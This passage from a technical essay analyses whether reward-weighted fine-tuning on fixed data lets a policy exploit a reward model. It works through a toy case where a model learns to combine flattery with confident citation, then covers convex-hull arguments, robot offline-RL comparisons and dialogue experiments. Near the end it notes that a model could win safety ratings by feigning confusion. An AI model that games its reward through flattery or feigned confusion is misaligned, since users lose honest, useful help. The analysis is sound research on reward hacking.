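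A method that searches for high scores has no such stopping point, and direct maximization produces the combination every time. The online objective with a KL penalty falls in between. If the reference policy is the independent policy with equal weights, and $\beta$ is still $1/\log 3$, the optimum gives each feature a probability of 0.6. The combination's probability is then 36%, the score is 1.2 and the true reward is 0.12. This optimum weights the unrecorded combination too, by a factor of 9.

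The 25% limit also holds only if the dataset stays fixed. Suppose the developer samples a second dataset from the reweighted policy, scores it and trains again. This time 18.4% of the responses have both features, and each of those responses has a weight of 9. Training raises each feature's probability to 9/13 and the combination's to 48%, and the true reward drops to −0.05.

### Why the averages have a limit and the combinations do not

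The independent policy belongs to the family of log-linear models. Such a model computes a list of features $\phi(y)$ for each response, multiplies them by parameters $\theta$ and exponentiates the sum:

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(y))}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{y}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(y))$$

Here the features are just F and C, each 0 or 1. The average log-probability under the weighted data distribution $q_w$ is $\theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_{q_w}[\phi]-\log Z(\theta)$. The gradient of $\log Z$ is the policy's own average of the features, so the gradient of the whole expression is

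$$\mathbb{E}_{q_w}[\phi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi(y)]$$

At the optimum this is zero, so the policy's average features equal the weighted averages in the data. The textbook *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives the same condition for ordinary maximum likelihood. The condition determines how often the policy flatters and how often it cites, but not how often it does both at once.

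*Inducing Features of Random Fields* explains that the log-linear model with the highest likelihood is also the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with the required averages, so it spreads probability over any combination that the averages do not rule out. A third feature, equal to 1 only when F and C occur together, would prevent this. Its average in the data is zero, so fitting it would drive the combination's probability toward zero. The paper builds models by joining simple features into compound ones like this. A lookup table amounts to having a separate feature for every response. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes the same trade-off in generating varied text, where the recorded joint distribution cannot form new combinations, while independent frequencies can but lose every dependency.

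The three recorded kinds are the points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). However we weight them, their average lies in the triangle with these corners, so the two rates add up to at most 1. This triangle is the data's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points.

A version of the support argument therefore holds even when the model generalizes. If the reward model's score is a weighted sum of features whose weighted averages in the data the policy matches, the policy's mean score equals the weighted mean score of the data, so it cannot exceed the score of the best recorded response. A single response can still score higher, as the combination does. The mean can too, if the reward model depends on something the policy doesn't match. For example, suppose the reward model adds a two-point bonus for having both features. No recorded response has both, so the weights and the policy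 stay the same, but the policy's limiting mean score rises from 1 to 1.5.

Limiting the average rate of each feature also only weakly protects against responses that combine them. The triangle allows a policy in which half the responses have both features and the other half have neither. Each feature then has an average rate of 1/2, which is permitted, but the policy's true reward is −0.5.

What decides the matter in fine-tuning is probably the model's starting point. *Inducing Features of Random Fields* allows any starting distribution $\pi_0$, which gives $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_0\exp(\theta\cdot\phi)$. Changing the parameters for F and C then leaves one quantity as it was:

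$$\frac{\pi(\text{both})\;\pi(\text{neither})}{\pi(\text{F only})\;\pi(\text{C only})}$$

The exponential factors cancel. This odds ratio is 1 for independent features, below 1 if the starting model tends to keep flattery and citation apart, and above 1 if it tends to put them together. Solving for the same averages as before gives quite different outcomes:

| Odds ratio of the starting model | Combination, equal weights → 3, 3, 1 | True reward, equal weights → 3, 3, 1 |
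|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% → 6.4% | 0.588 → 0.665 |
| 1 | 11.1% → 18.4% | 0.333 → 0.306 |
| 10 | 22.2% → 31.0% | 0 → −0.073 |

The combination becomes more frequent in every row, but in the first row the policy improves, so an off-support response can more than double in frequency without exploitation.

### What carries over to a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, ends in an output layer that is log-linear. The earlier layers turn the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector $h$, and the output layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix to get the number for each token. If training reaches a point where the gradient for this matrix is zero, then for every token $v$

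$$\sum_{i,t} w_i\,\Big(\mathbf{1}[y_{i,t}=v]-\pi_\theta(v\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\Big)\,h_{i,t}=0$$

where $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens of response $i$ before position $t$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if $v$ really came next and 0 otherwise. If one entry of $h$ is constant, the equation makes the average predicted probability of each token equal to its weighted frequency in the data.

This result is much narrower than the one for the toy model. The equation concerns single tokens, while flattery is a property of a phrase or a whole response. It also averages only over prefixes (the prompt plus the tokens so far) from the dataset. When the policy generates text, it continues its own prefixes, which the sum leaves out. The rates of flattery and citation in generated text can therefore lie outside the triangle even if the output layer is trained perfectly.

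Whether a transformer behaves like the independent policy or like the lookup table depends on what $h$ retains. Suppose each response first flatters or doesn't, then cites or doesn't. If $h$ retains nothing about the opening by the time the model either cites or doesn't, the model can learn only one citation rate, 3/7, and the combination appears in 18.4% of responses. If $h$ distinguishes the two openings, the model can learn that a citation never follows flattery. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes this second case for an output layer trained on fixed vectors. It gives conditions under which training approaches the exact next-token frequencies for every prefix in the data. The probability of a token that never followed a prefix shrinks exponentially toward zero as the parameters grow in the right direction.

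A transformer may take a while to learn to use the opening. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that the gradient can be zero or nearly zero at solutions that predict the next token correctly from only part of the context. A model at such a solution could cite at the same rate after every opening, and training would be slow to correct it.

There is direct evidence of a mismatch on prefixes the model writes itself. If training on human text carried over perfectly to the model's own text, its entropy per token while writing would equal its average loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the two in four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. Over the length of a passage, the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy on the models' own text rose. *Calibration,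 Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported this rise in older models. Larger models were hardly better on encyclopedia articles and stories, and moderately better on computer programs. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but did not remove the mismatch, and in the largest models the entropy became too low. These measurements cover only entropy, so we can't tell from them how far the rate of a feature such as flattery would drift.

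Stopping training early loosens the match further, since the gradient isn't zero yet. A penalty on large parameters also loosens it. *Constrained Approximate Maximum Entropy Learning of Markov Random Fields* (2012) notes that such a penalty replaces exact equality of the averages with a penalty on their difference. A starting model that flatters in 80% of its responses and cites in 80% lies outside the triangle, and a short training run may leave it there. Short training may also favor recombination. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) found that image generators learn coarse structure first and only later learn details that depend on individual training examples.

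### Experiments with unseen combinations

Real networks recombine features more readily when they have seen more combinations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained image generators on pictures of disks with about 2,000 possible combinations of size, position and color. Generators that saw only 10 to 20 combinations reproduced them almost exactly. With around 100, they also produced many new ones, and making the network eight times larger or doubling the data made no difference. In another test, one arrangement of shapes appeared in only about a quarter of the available colors. When there were 81 combinations of shape and color, the generators spread this arrangement almost evenly over all the colors but produced it about as often as it appeared in the training set, as feature matching predicts. When there were 16, they rarely gave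 it a new color. By this standard, a network would probably memorize the toy dataset, which has three combinations.

*Seen to Unseen* (2023) tested dialogue models on pairs of an emotion and a dialogue act, such as a question, that were missing from the training data. One model, which received the two attributes as codes, expressed the right emotion in 71.3% of replies for familiar pairs and 67.3% for new ones. Its accuracy on the dialogue act fell from 43.2% to 33.5%.

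*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed experiment on language. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write short texts that used one, two or three skills, such as metaphor, and kept the 13,957 texts that GPT-4 then graded with full marks. Training on these texts is weighted likelihood with a weight of 1 for each text kept and 0 for each text rejected. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The tests below used skills from other fields, such as logic and common sense, which the models had seen in training only one at a time. A model passes a test if at least one of its three attempts gets full marks.

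| Model | Training texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| | one skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| | up to two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| | up to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | none | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| | one skill each | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| | up to two skills | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
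| | up to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset thus made the models better at producing combinations of skills that the dataset lacked, including combinations of more skills than any training text had. The gain doesn't seem to come from a GPT-4 grading bias toward its own style, since LLaMA-2's success rate with three skills from the full set rose from 7% to 57% when Claude 3 Opus was the grader. High costs ruled out repeated runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

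The rows for single-skill texts match the toy dataset most closely, but they only partly support the toy model. Such texts helped Mistral combine three skills but did almost nothing for LLaMA-2. The models needed some examples of combined skills to learn to combine skills in general, and the toy data contain none. The prompts also named the skills they wanted, whereas flattery and confident citation would have to appear together without being requested. The results also don't prove that the models left the support of their pre-training text. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues estimate a chance of about 11% that a random combination of five uncommon skills and a topic already appeared there. On five-skill tests that drew on all skills, the models succeeded in at most 6% of cases, even with some four-skill texts added to the training data.

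In later work, too, a few examples of combining skills matter a great deal. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026), Wei, Du and colleagues added 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones, and the score on a benchmark of complex instructions rose from −22.75 to 23.91. That benchmark doesn't isolate unseen combinations, so better examples may account for part of the rise. *Select and Improve* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, in algebra. Online reinforcement learning taught a model to solve longer chains of problems if the earlier fine-tuning data included chains of two, but brought no improvement if it didn't, even though the model could solve each part. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both.

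*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) is the most direct follow-up to the 2024 experiment, since Kaur and Arora worked on both. Its models built arithmetic expressions to reach a target number, and after reinforcement learning they solved larger problems using expressions with shapes that had not appeared in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on chains of two problems raised its accuracy on chains of three from 46% to 74%. But both results come from online training, so they don't show what training on a fixed dataset would achieve.

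Two comparisons suggest that it would do less. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out sequences of insertions and deletions in data structures. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer problems, where models trained with reinforcement learning did better. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that supervised models overfit the combinations that were frequent in training. Both results support the view that the support argument describes what usually happens. They are weaker evidence about flattery and citation, because a chain of calculations fails if any step fails, while these two habits of style only have to appear in the same response.

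Results conflict even when skills are deliberately trained separately. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trained a new token for each of two reasoning skills, never showing the two skills together, and a 3-billion-parameter model given both tokens then used both skills in one text. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested separately learned skills on digit tasks and record editing. Mean accuracy was at most 7.6% when the model had to apply two skills in one pass, but at least 88.2% when it applied them in two separate passes. For one set of skills, further training on combinations brought accuracy to 90.4% on the combinations used in that training, but accuracy was only 10.4% when the first skill in the combination had been left out of it.

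## Advantage-weighted regression in simulated robots: actions between the data points

The experiments on combining skills often compared training methods that differed in several ways at once. Simulated robots allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can train one value function on recorded data, derive policies from it by different methods, and measure how well each policy does the task in the simulator.

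### Three policies from one value function

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in eight environments, including a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen and several simulated bodies that walk or hop. They first trained each value function without using a policy, then extracted a policy from it in three ways.

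Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the weighted likelihood method of Peng and colleagues, imitates the recorded actions with weights of $\exp(\alpha A)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\alpha$ is $1/\beta$ in the earlier notation. DDPG+BC (deep deterministic policy gradient plus behavioral cloning) follows the slope of the value function to shift the policy's average action toward higher estimated values, while a plain imitation term keeps the policy near the data. Selecting from Behavior Candidates (SfBC), which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, imitates the data without weights. It then samples several actions from the resulting policy, up to 64 in this comparison, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

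For each environment, Park and colleagues used two methods of learning values and varied the amount of data, which took 15,488 training runs in total. One of the methods was implicit Q-learning, which estimates how good the best actions are while looking only at recorded ones. With it, the average scores over all amounts of data were as follows (scales differ between rows):

| Environment | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
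|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| exorl-cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| gc-antmaze-large, maze with any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| antmaze-large, maze with a given goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| d4rl-hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| d4rl-walker2d | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| gc-roboverse, robot arm seen through images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of the 16 combinations of environment and value learning. AWR still beat SfBC in six of the 16. The gap between AWR and DDPG+BC was widest on the walker and cheetah data, which came from policies that explored without any task, so good actions were presumably rare. Raising $\alpha$ to 100 did not fix AWR's poor performance on the walker.

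This is the best evidence that a fixed dataset constrains weighted likelihood. The methods shared one value function with the same errors, and DDPG+BC, which adjusted its actions to increase their estimated value, usually did better than the method that only copied recorded actions. The scores measure performance in the simulator, so DDPG+BC gained true reward by moving away from the data. But Park and colleagues chose $\alpha$, or the number of candidates, separately for each setting according to performance in the simulator. This tuning, which a developer without a trusted scorer could not do, discards the values at which a policy exploited the value function most badly.

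### Why AWR fell behind

One of the three reasons Park and colleagues suggest is that AWR's actions always lie within the convex hull of the dataset's actions. If an action is a single number, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. DDPG+BC can produce actions outside the hull. In a plot of actions from the walker, AWR's cluster around zero, while those of DDPG+BC are more spread out. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) adopts AWR "to remain inside the convex hull of dataset actions".

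Another reason is that exponential weights leave few effective samples. A recorded action with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts as much as 2,981 actions with a weight of $e^2$. A common measure of the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For one action with the larger weight and 1,000 with the smaller, it comes to 1.8. In the maze with any goal, with the smallest dataset and $\alpha=3$, AWR's loss on its training data kept improving while its loss on held-out data got much worse. *OGPO* (2026), a method for robots controlled by vision-language models, caps the weights so that a few samples cannot dominate, and keeps an ordinary imitation term.

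The remaining reason is memorization, which Kozakowski and colleagues found to be a problem when the data contain only one action per state. If no state occurs twice, a flexible enough network can learn every recorded action, good or bad, and AWR then becomes unweighted imitation.

The last two explanations can both be right, at different stages of training. Early on, a few samples with large weights dominate the gradient. If training goes on long enough, the lightly weighted samples catch up and all samples count equally. Park and colleagues did not measure how much each reason contributes, and they present memorization only as a theoretical possibility.

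### A convex hull is not a support

The hull claim sounds like a guarantee that the policy stays near the data, but the hull includes the gaps between data points. Suppose a state has two recorded actions, −1 with weight 1 and +1 with weight 3, and the policy is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Weighted likelihood gives

$$m=\frac{1\cdot(-1)+3\cdot 1}{4}=0.5,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1\cdot(-1-0.5)^2+3\cdot(1-0.5)^2}{4}=0.75$$

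About 62% of this policy's actions fall between −0.9 and 0.9, where there are no data, and about 32% fall beyond −1 or +1, outside the hull altogether. The hull claim therefore holds for the mean action and not for every sample. Other weights give the following:

| Weights of −1 and +1 | Mean | Standard deviation | Between −0.9 and 0.9 | Below −1 | Above +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 63% | 16% | 16% |
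| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 62% | 4% | 28% |
| 1 and 99 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 34% | 0% | 46% |

Moderate reweighting hardly changes how often the policy produces actions outside the range of the data, since that depends mainly on the shape of the Gaussian. It does change where those actions fall, and the share of all actions above +1 rises from 16% to 28% when the weights go from equal to a ratio of 1 to 3.

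This can produce reward-model exploitation. Suppose the value function estimates that every action $a$ is worth exactly $a$, which is right up to +1, but any larger action makes the robot fall, for a true reward of −4. Changing the weights on the recorded actions −1 and +1 from equal to 1 and 3 raises the policy's average estimated value from 0 to 0.5 but lowers its average true reward from −0.88 to −1.06, even though the value function is accurate on both recorded actions. As with flattery and citation, this happens only if the unrecorded outcome is bad enough. If a fall were worth more than about −2.5, the true reward would have risen. If the robot's controls clip every command to between −1 and +1, actions outside that range become recorded ones, and the only unrecorded actions left are those between −1 and +1.

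Park and colleagues gave their AWR policies a fixed standard deviation of 1, which makes this Gaussian wider still. With a fixed width, weighted likelihood amounts to weighted least squares, so the best mean is again the weighted average of the actions, provided the policy can fit each state separately. If a policy whose mean is a linear function of the state is fit with equal weights to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with actions 0, 0, 0 and 1, it predicts −0.2 at state 1, which is outside the range of actions in the data. A large network would fit those four points easily, but it still has to extrapolate in states it has not seen.

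### More expressive policies

Chen and colleagues argue that weighted regression cannot reliably avoid unseen actions if the policy is a Gaussian with one peak. To show this, they built a task in which a car starts between two endpoints and earns the same reward for reaching either in time, so the best action is always full throttle in one direction or the other (−1 or +1). About half the recorded trips end at each side. AWR scored 0 out of 100 because averaging left and right throttle leaves the car in place. When they removed the trips to the left endpoint, AWR scored 96.3. SfBC scored 100 on both datasets.

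SfBC avoids the averaging by imitating the data with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections and can represent a distribution of actions with several separate peaks. It uses the value function only when the robot has to act. Chen and colleagues' program draws candidate actions from the diffusion model and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q)$, where $Q$ is the estimated value. *IDQL*, by Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), works similarly but gets its values from implicit Q-learning and usually picks the candidate with the highest value. IDQL's total score across six maze tasks was 474.6, compared with 378.0 for implicit Q-learning followed by AWR with a Gaussian.

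The drawback of this remedy is that the value function now scores new actions generated by the policy. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a simple diffusion network produced many outliers even on two-dimensional toy data, and they warn that a value function may wrongly rate such outliers highly. Their results fit this warning. With the simple network, performance fell as the number of candidates grew, especially in the mazes. With a better-regularized network, more candidates helped or made little difference. Drawing more candidates raises the expected maximum of the estimated values in a state, so a fall in performance would be consistent with choosing actions whose values are overestimated, although they did not report the estimated values next to the scores. The harm comes from selecting among new actions, a step that weighted likelihood on a fixed dataset does not have.

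Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tried keeping the weights in training and using the diffusion model directly as the policy. With one action sampled per state, this weighted version usually did worse than their own method. When it could also choose among 64 candidate actions, it did about as well at best, so the weights added nothing. They point to the memorization problem as an explanation.

Other recent methods change the weighting or the targets. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a robot-control model trained on all the data. Instead of weighting the actions, it gives the model an extra input that indicates how good each one was. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps exponential weights but first replaces each recorded action with a nearby one that the value function rates higher, so that the policy can improve on the data. This gives up the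 protection described in the claim, because what the policy imitates now depends on the value function's scores for unrecorded actions.

### Weights that fade with training

Evidence that networks can outgrow their weights comes from classification. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training the weights had a strong effect. After 1,000 passes over the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label to a test image, while networks with the same weights and different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. (The first figure benefits from taking a majority vote over nine starting points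 for each weighting.)

The explanation draws on theory about linear networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, without misclassifying any of them. The boundary between the classes then approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how heavily each is weighted. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect the result through the margin and the balance between the training distribution and the target distribution.

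Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early transformer, on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT was usually fine-tuned for three or four passes over the data, but with the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Du and colleagues trained for two passes in their experiment with 10,000 prompts, so the weights should still have a large effect on what the network learns. In Byrd and Lipton's image experiments, a penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

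When a language model's training data has only one response to a prompt, that response's weight can fade, as it can for an image with one label. When a prompt has several responses, their relative weights do not fade in this way, because the exact optimum preserves them. Fading has mixed effects on safety because it removes the reward model's influence, including its mistakes, but also restores the bad responses that the weights were meant to suppress.

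Deleting data is different from giving it a small weight. When Byrd and Lipton removed some examples of one class, the networks' predictions shifted toward the other class, and the shift persisted even when the researchers adjusted the weights to compensate. Filtering out a response, which gives it a weight of zero, therefore has a more lasting effect than giving it a weight of 0.01, which a long enough training run can overcome.

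### States outside the data

The limits above all concern states in the data, but Park and colleagues found that performance depended mostly on states outside it. They took policies trained by implicit Q-learning and AWR and compared their actions with an expert policy's on three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and states that the trained policies reached while acting. They then let the trained policies continue training with new experience in six tasks, including two mazes and three tasks for a robot hand.

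In many of these tasks, the errors on training states and held-out states stayed flat while the policy improved. Only the error on states that the policy reached on its own fell, and it predicted performance better than the other two. Policies trained offline were apparently already about as accurate as they could get on states like those in the data. Park and colleagues acknowledge that distance from one expert's action is an imperfect measure, because a state may have several good actions that are far apart.

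Another of their experiments shows that a good fit to the data may determine little about how a policy acts elsewhere. They trained two policies by plain imitation to steer the robot through the maze. One received the robot's position as two coordinates, and the other received the same coordinates passed through 64 smooth, step-like functions. The inputs carried exactly the same information, and the policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states. Yet one performed much better because it made smaller errors on the states it reached while acting. The dataset and objective were the same, so the difference came from how each network generalized.

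Datasets collected with noisier actions covered more states, and policies trained on them generally did better even though the recorded actions were worse. Moving each action slightly in the direction that raised its estimated value, while the robot was acting, also improved performance in many tasks. In these simulations, the value function was therefore often a better guide than the policy in places the data did not cover well. This weakens the assumption that errors outside the data are always large, though Park and colleagues again tuned the size of the adjustment for each group of tasks.

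### From motor commands to text

The averaging problem does not arise with a single token. If a language model is trained on "left" with weight 1 and "right" with weight 3 in the same context, it can learn probabilities of 25% and 75%, and there is no token halfway between them. Its softmax can have as many peaks as there are tokens. A whole response can fall between recorded ones by combining their features, but a language model can make such a response less likely than any of the recorded ones. A Gaussian cannot do this for an action between two recorded actions, because it has only one peak.

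The comparison with DDPG+BC doesn't carry over directly either, because Park and colleagues studied only continuous actions. They note that the method has no straightforward version for discrete actions, since it needs to move an action slightly along the slope of the value function. The closest evidence for text comes from *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to operate Android phones by writing commands, such as one to click at given coordinates. Working from recorded data, they sampled several commands from the current policy for each screen and trained the policy to imitate the one the value function rated highest. In their experiments this was more effective than AWR, which learns from only one action per state. So copying recorded responses seems to lower performance with text outputs as well. But their method also uses scores for commands that were never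 tried, so errors in those scores can directly affect what the policy learns.

The finding about unseen states probably carries over best to language models, where new prompts and half-finished answers that depart from the data are unseen states. Robots have a fixed range of possible movements, and a noisy enough dataset can cover much of the space around a good path. No realistic text dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the prefixes a model may reach, so how the network generalizes should matter at least as much as it does for robots.

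## Reward-weighted fine-tuning on dialogue data: what was measured

Researchers can measure any policy's true reward in a simulator, but for a conversation they need people or a trusted scorer. Most experiments with reward-weighted fine-tuning use reward models instead. This weakens the results of Du and colleagues, who used one reward model for both the weights and the main grades. Three experiments from 2023 and one from 2025 measured different things. The 2023 experiments used models of 125 million to 8 billion parameters, which current models would easily beat, but their comparisons between training methods are still relevant to exploitation.

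### Four experiments

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human comparisons of responses, used it to score about 100,000 responses, and rescaled the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways. Filtering kept only the responses that scored above 0. Reward-weighted regression weighted each response by $\exp(r/5)$, where $r$ is its rescaled score. Conditional training weighted every response equally but added its score to the prompt, so that a user could later ask for a high-scoring answer.

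In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) used their method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 143,000 conversations with an assistant. Each conversation came with two responses, and A-LoL used only the one people had preferred. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored these preferred responses. A response's advantage is its score minus an estimate of what the starting model would score in the same conversation. A-LoL discards responses with a negative advantage, about a third of them, and weights the rest by advantage. It also multiplies each weight by the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model, clipped to between 0.1 and 1.9. One variant leaves out this ratio, which makes it ordinary weighted likelihood. Weighted behavior cloning, one of the comparison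 methods, is also ordinary weighted likelihood, but uses the score itself as the weight.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) is mostly about online training, but an appendix covers a fixed dataset. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues scored all the responses in a similar set of conversations with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and trained models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters, using methods that included advantage-weighted regression.

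Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answer questions from six datasets. In each conversation, a simulated user asked the question, told the model to think harder, and requested a final answer. The model had three conversations per question, at different sampling temperatures. GPT-4o, rather than a trained reward model, gave each conversation an overall score from 0 to 10. Their method ReFit weights each conversation by its score. A second method, SWiFt, first subtracts the average score for the question and divides by the standard deviation, so some of its weights are negative.

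None of the four papers reported the average score of the weighted data, which is the score a policy would get if it only moved probability among recorded responses.

| Experiment | Score of the policy's own responses | Average score of the data | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | not reported | not reported | people and GPT-4 |
| Baheti and colleagues | second reward model | unweighted, on test conversations | people and GPT-4, for some methods |
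| Zhu and colleagues, fixed data | same reward model | not reported | none |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | GPT-4o | not reported | known correct answers |

### Policies that outscore their data

Baheti and colleagues graded the trained policies on about 8,200 test conversations, using a larger reward model than the one that set the training weights. This is better than reusing the same model, though both came from the Open Assistant project and may share some errors. In the table, diversity is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

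| Responses | Score | Average length | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the test data | 50.3 | 46.7 | 0.471 |
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.246 |
| More training with equal weights | 51.9 | 43.3 | 0.336 |
| Weighted by score | 54.8 | 42.7 | 0.380 |
| Weighted by positive advantage | 56.4 | 40.7 | 0.400 |
| A-LoL, probability ratio for each token | 57.6 | 40.1 | 0.464 |
| Online method (PPO) | 48.0 | 16.9 | 0.381 |

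Every policy trained offline scored above the preferred responses, including the one trained with equal weights, so this alone is weak evidence that a policy went beyond its data. All the policies generated text by taking the most probable token at each step, which avoids the occasional blunders that lower an average score. The effect of the weights is better measured against the equal-weight policy's score of 51.9. Weighting by score added 2.9 points, and weighting by positive advantage added 4.5.

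These gains must come from generalization. The training data had one preferred response per conversation, so, as in the second experiment of Du and colleagues, the weights could act only through the parameters that all conversations share. The test conversations were also new. Training on highly weighted responses therefore led the model to produce higher-scoring responses outside the dataset, as the reply to the support argument predicts. The reward-model scores alone don't establish that those responses were better.

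Nor do we know that the policies scored higher than the weighted data. Baheti and colleagues drew training examples with probability proportional to their scores and then weighted them by score as well, so a response's weight was in effect the square of its score. If the scores run from 0 to 100, average 50.3 and spread symmetrically with standard deviation $s$, their weighted average is

$$50.3+\frac{2\cdot 50.3\,s^2}{50.3^2+s^2}$$

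With $s=11$, this average is about 54.9, slightly above the policy's 54.8. The true spread could easily be that large. The average is also an imperfect benchmark, because the weights favor conversations in which it is easy to score well.

The reward model's scores for new responses affect the result in two ways. The estimate used to compute the advantage is based on scores for the starting model's responses to 280 validation conversations, one response per conversation, so these scores affect which training responses the method discards. Baheti and colleagues also chose the saved version of each policy with the highest validation score, which is a mild form of searching for a high score.

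Zhu and colleagues found much smaller gains. Advantage-weighted regression did better than implicit language Q-learning, which learns values for text from recorded data, but they conclude that offline training could not help much after supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the recorded responses were too different from what the fine-tuned models wrote. The test used one random seed, and the same reward model set the weights and graded the results. The score hardly rose, so there is little sign that training exploited the reward model, but without a separate evaluation we can't tell how true reward changed.

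Zhu and colleagues' own method, advantage-induced policy alignment, did badly on the fixed dataset. It gives each recorded response a target log-probability and penalizes the policy's squared distance from it. The theory guarantees that the policy matches the target only on responses that the data cover. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in score to the difference between those responses and the ones the trained policy produces. If they are right, the policy produced responses unlike those in the data and the reward model scored them lower, so the policy generalized poorly but did not exploit the reward model.

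### What people and GPT-4 thought

Human judges found the per-token version of A-LoL more helpful than the dataset's preferred response in 49% of 134 comparisons and less helpful in 38%. In 49 conversations designed to provoke harmful answers, they judged it safer in 63% and less safe in 14%. GPT-4 also clearly favored it on both helpfulness and safety. At least part of the higher score therefore reflected better responses.

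But these judgments cannot isolate the effect of weighting, because neither the two plain weighted-likelihood policies nor the policy trained with equal weights was compared with the data. GPT-4 judged the starting model's answers more helpful than the preferred responses in 24% of cases, compared with 54% for standard A-LoL. The reward-model score rose by 12.6 points from the starting model to standard A-LoL, but further training with equal weights would have raised it by 7.2 points.

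The safety result also depends on what counts as a good response. One user asked for the best way to break someone's hand. The preferred response in the data suggested a big stick, while the response from the model trained with standard A-LoL was that it didn't understand the question, followed by a request to rephrase it. People and GPT-4 both correctly judged the second response safer. A policy could win many such comparisons by feigning confusion, which is safe but not what a developer wants from an assistant.

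Baheti and colleagues write that A-LoL is "also susceptible to reward hacking", though less than other methods, and recommend human evaluation. They did not test how susceptible it is. They emphasize that training is stable, but by this they mean that the score varied little between random seeds, which would also happen if every run exploited the reward model in the same way. They also read the 50 preferred responses with the lowest advantages and found 26 of them unsafe, which suggests that the reward model was good at finding bad responses. Exploitation depends more on the responses with the highest weights, and they report no similar check of those.

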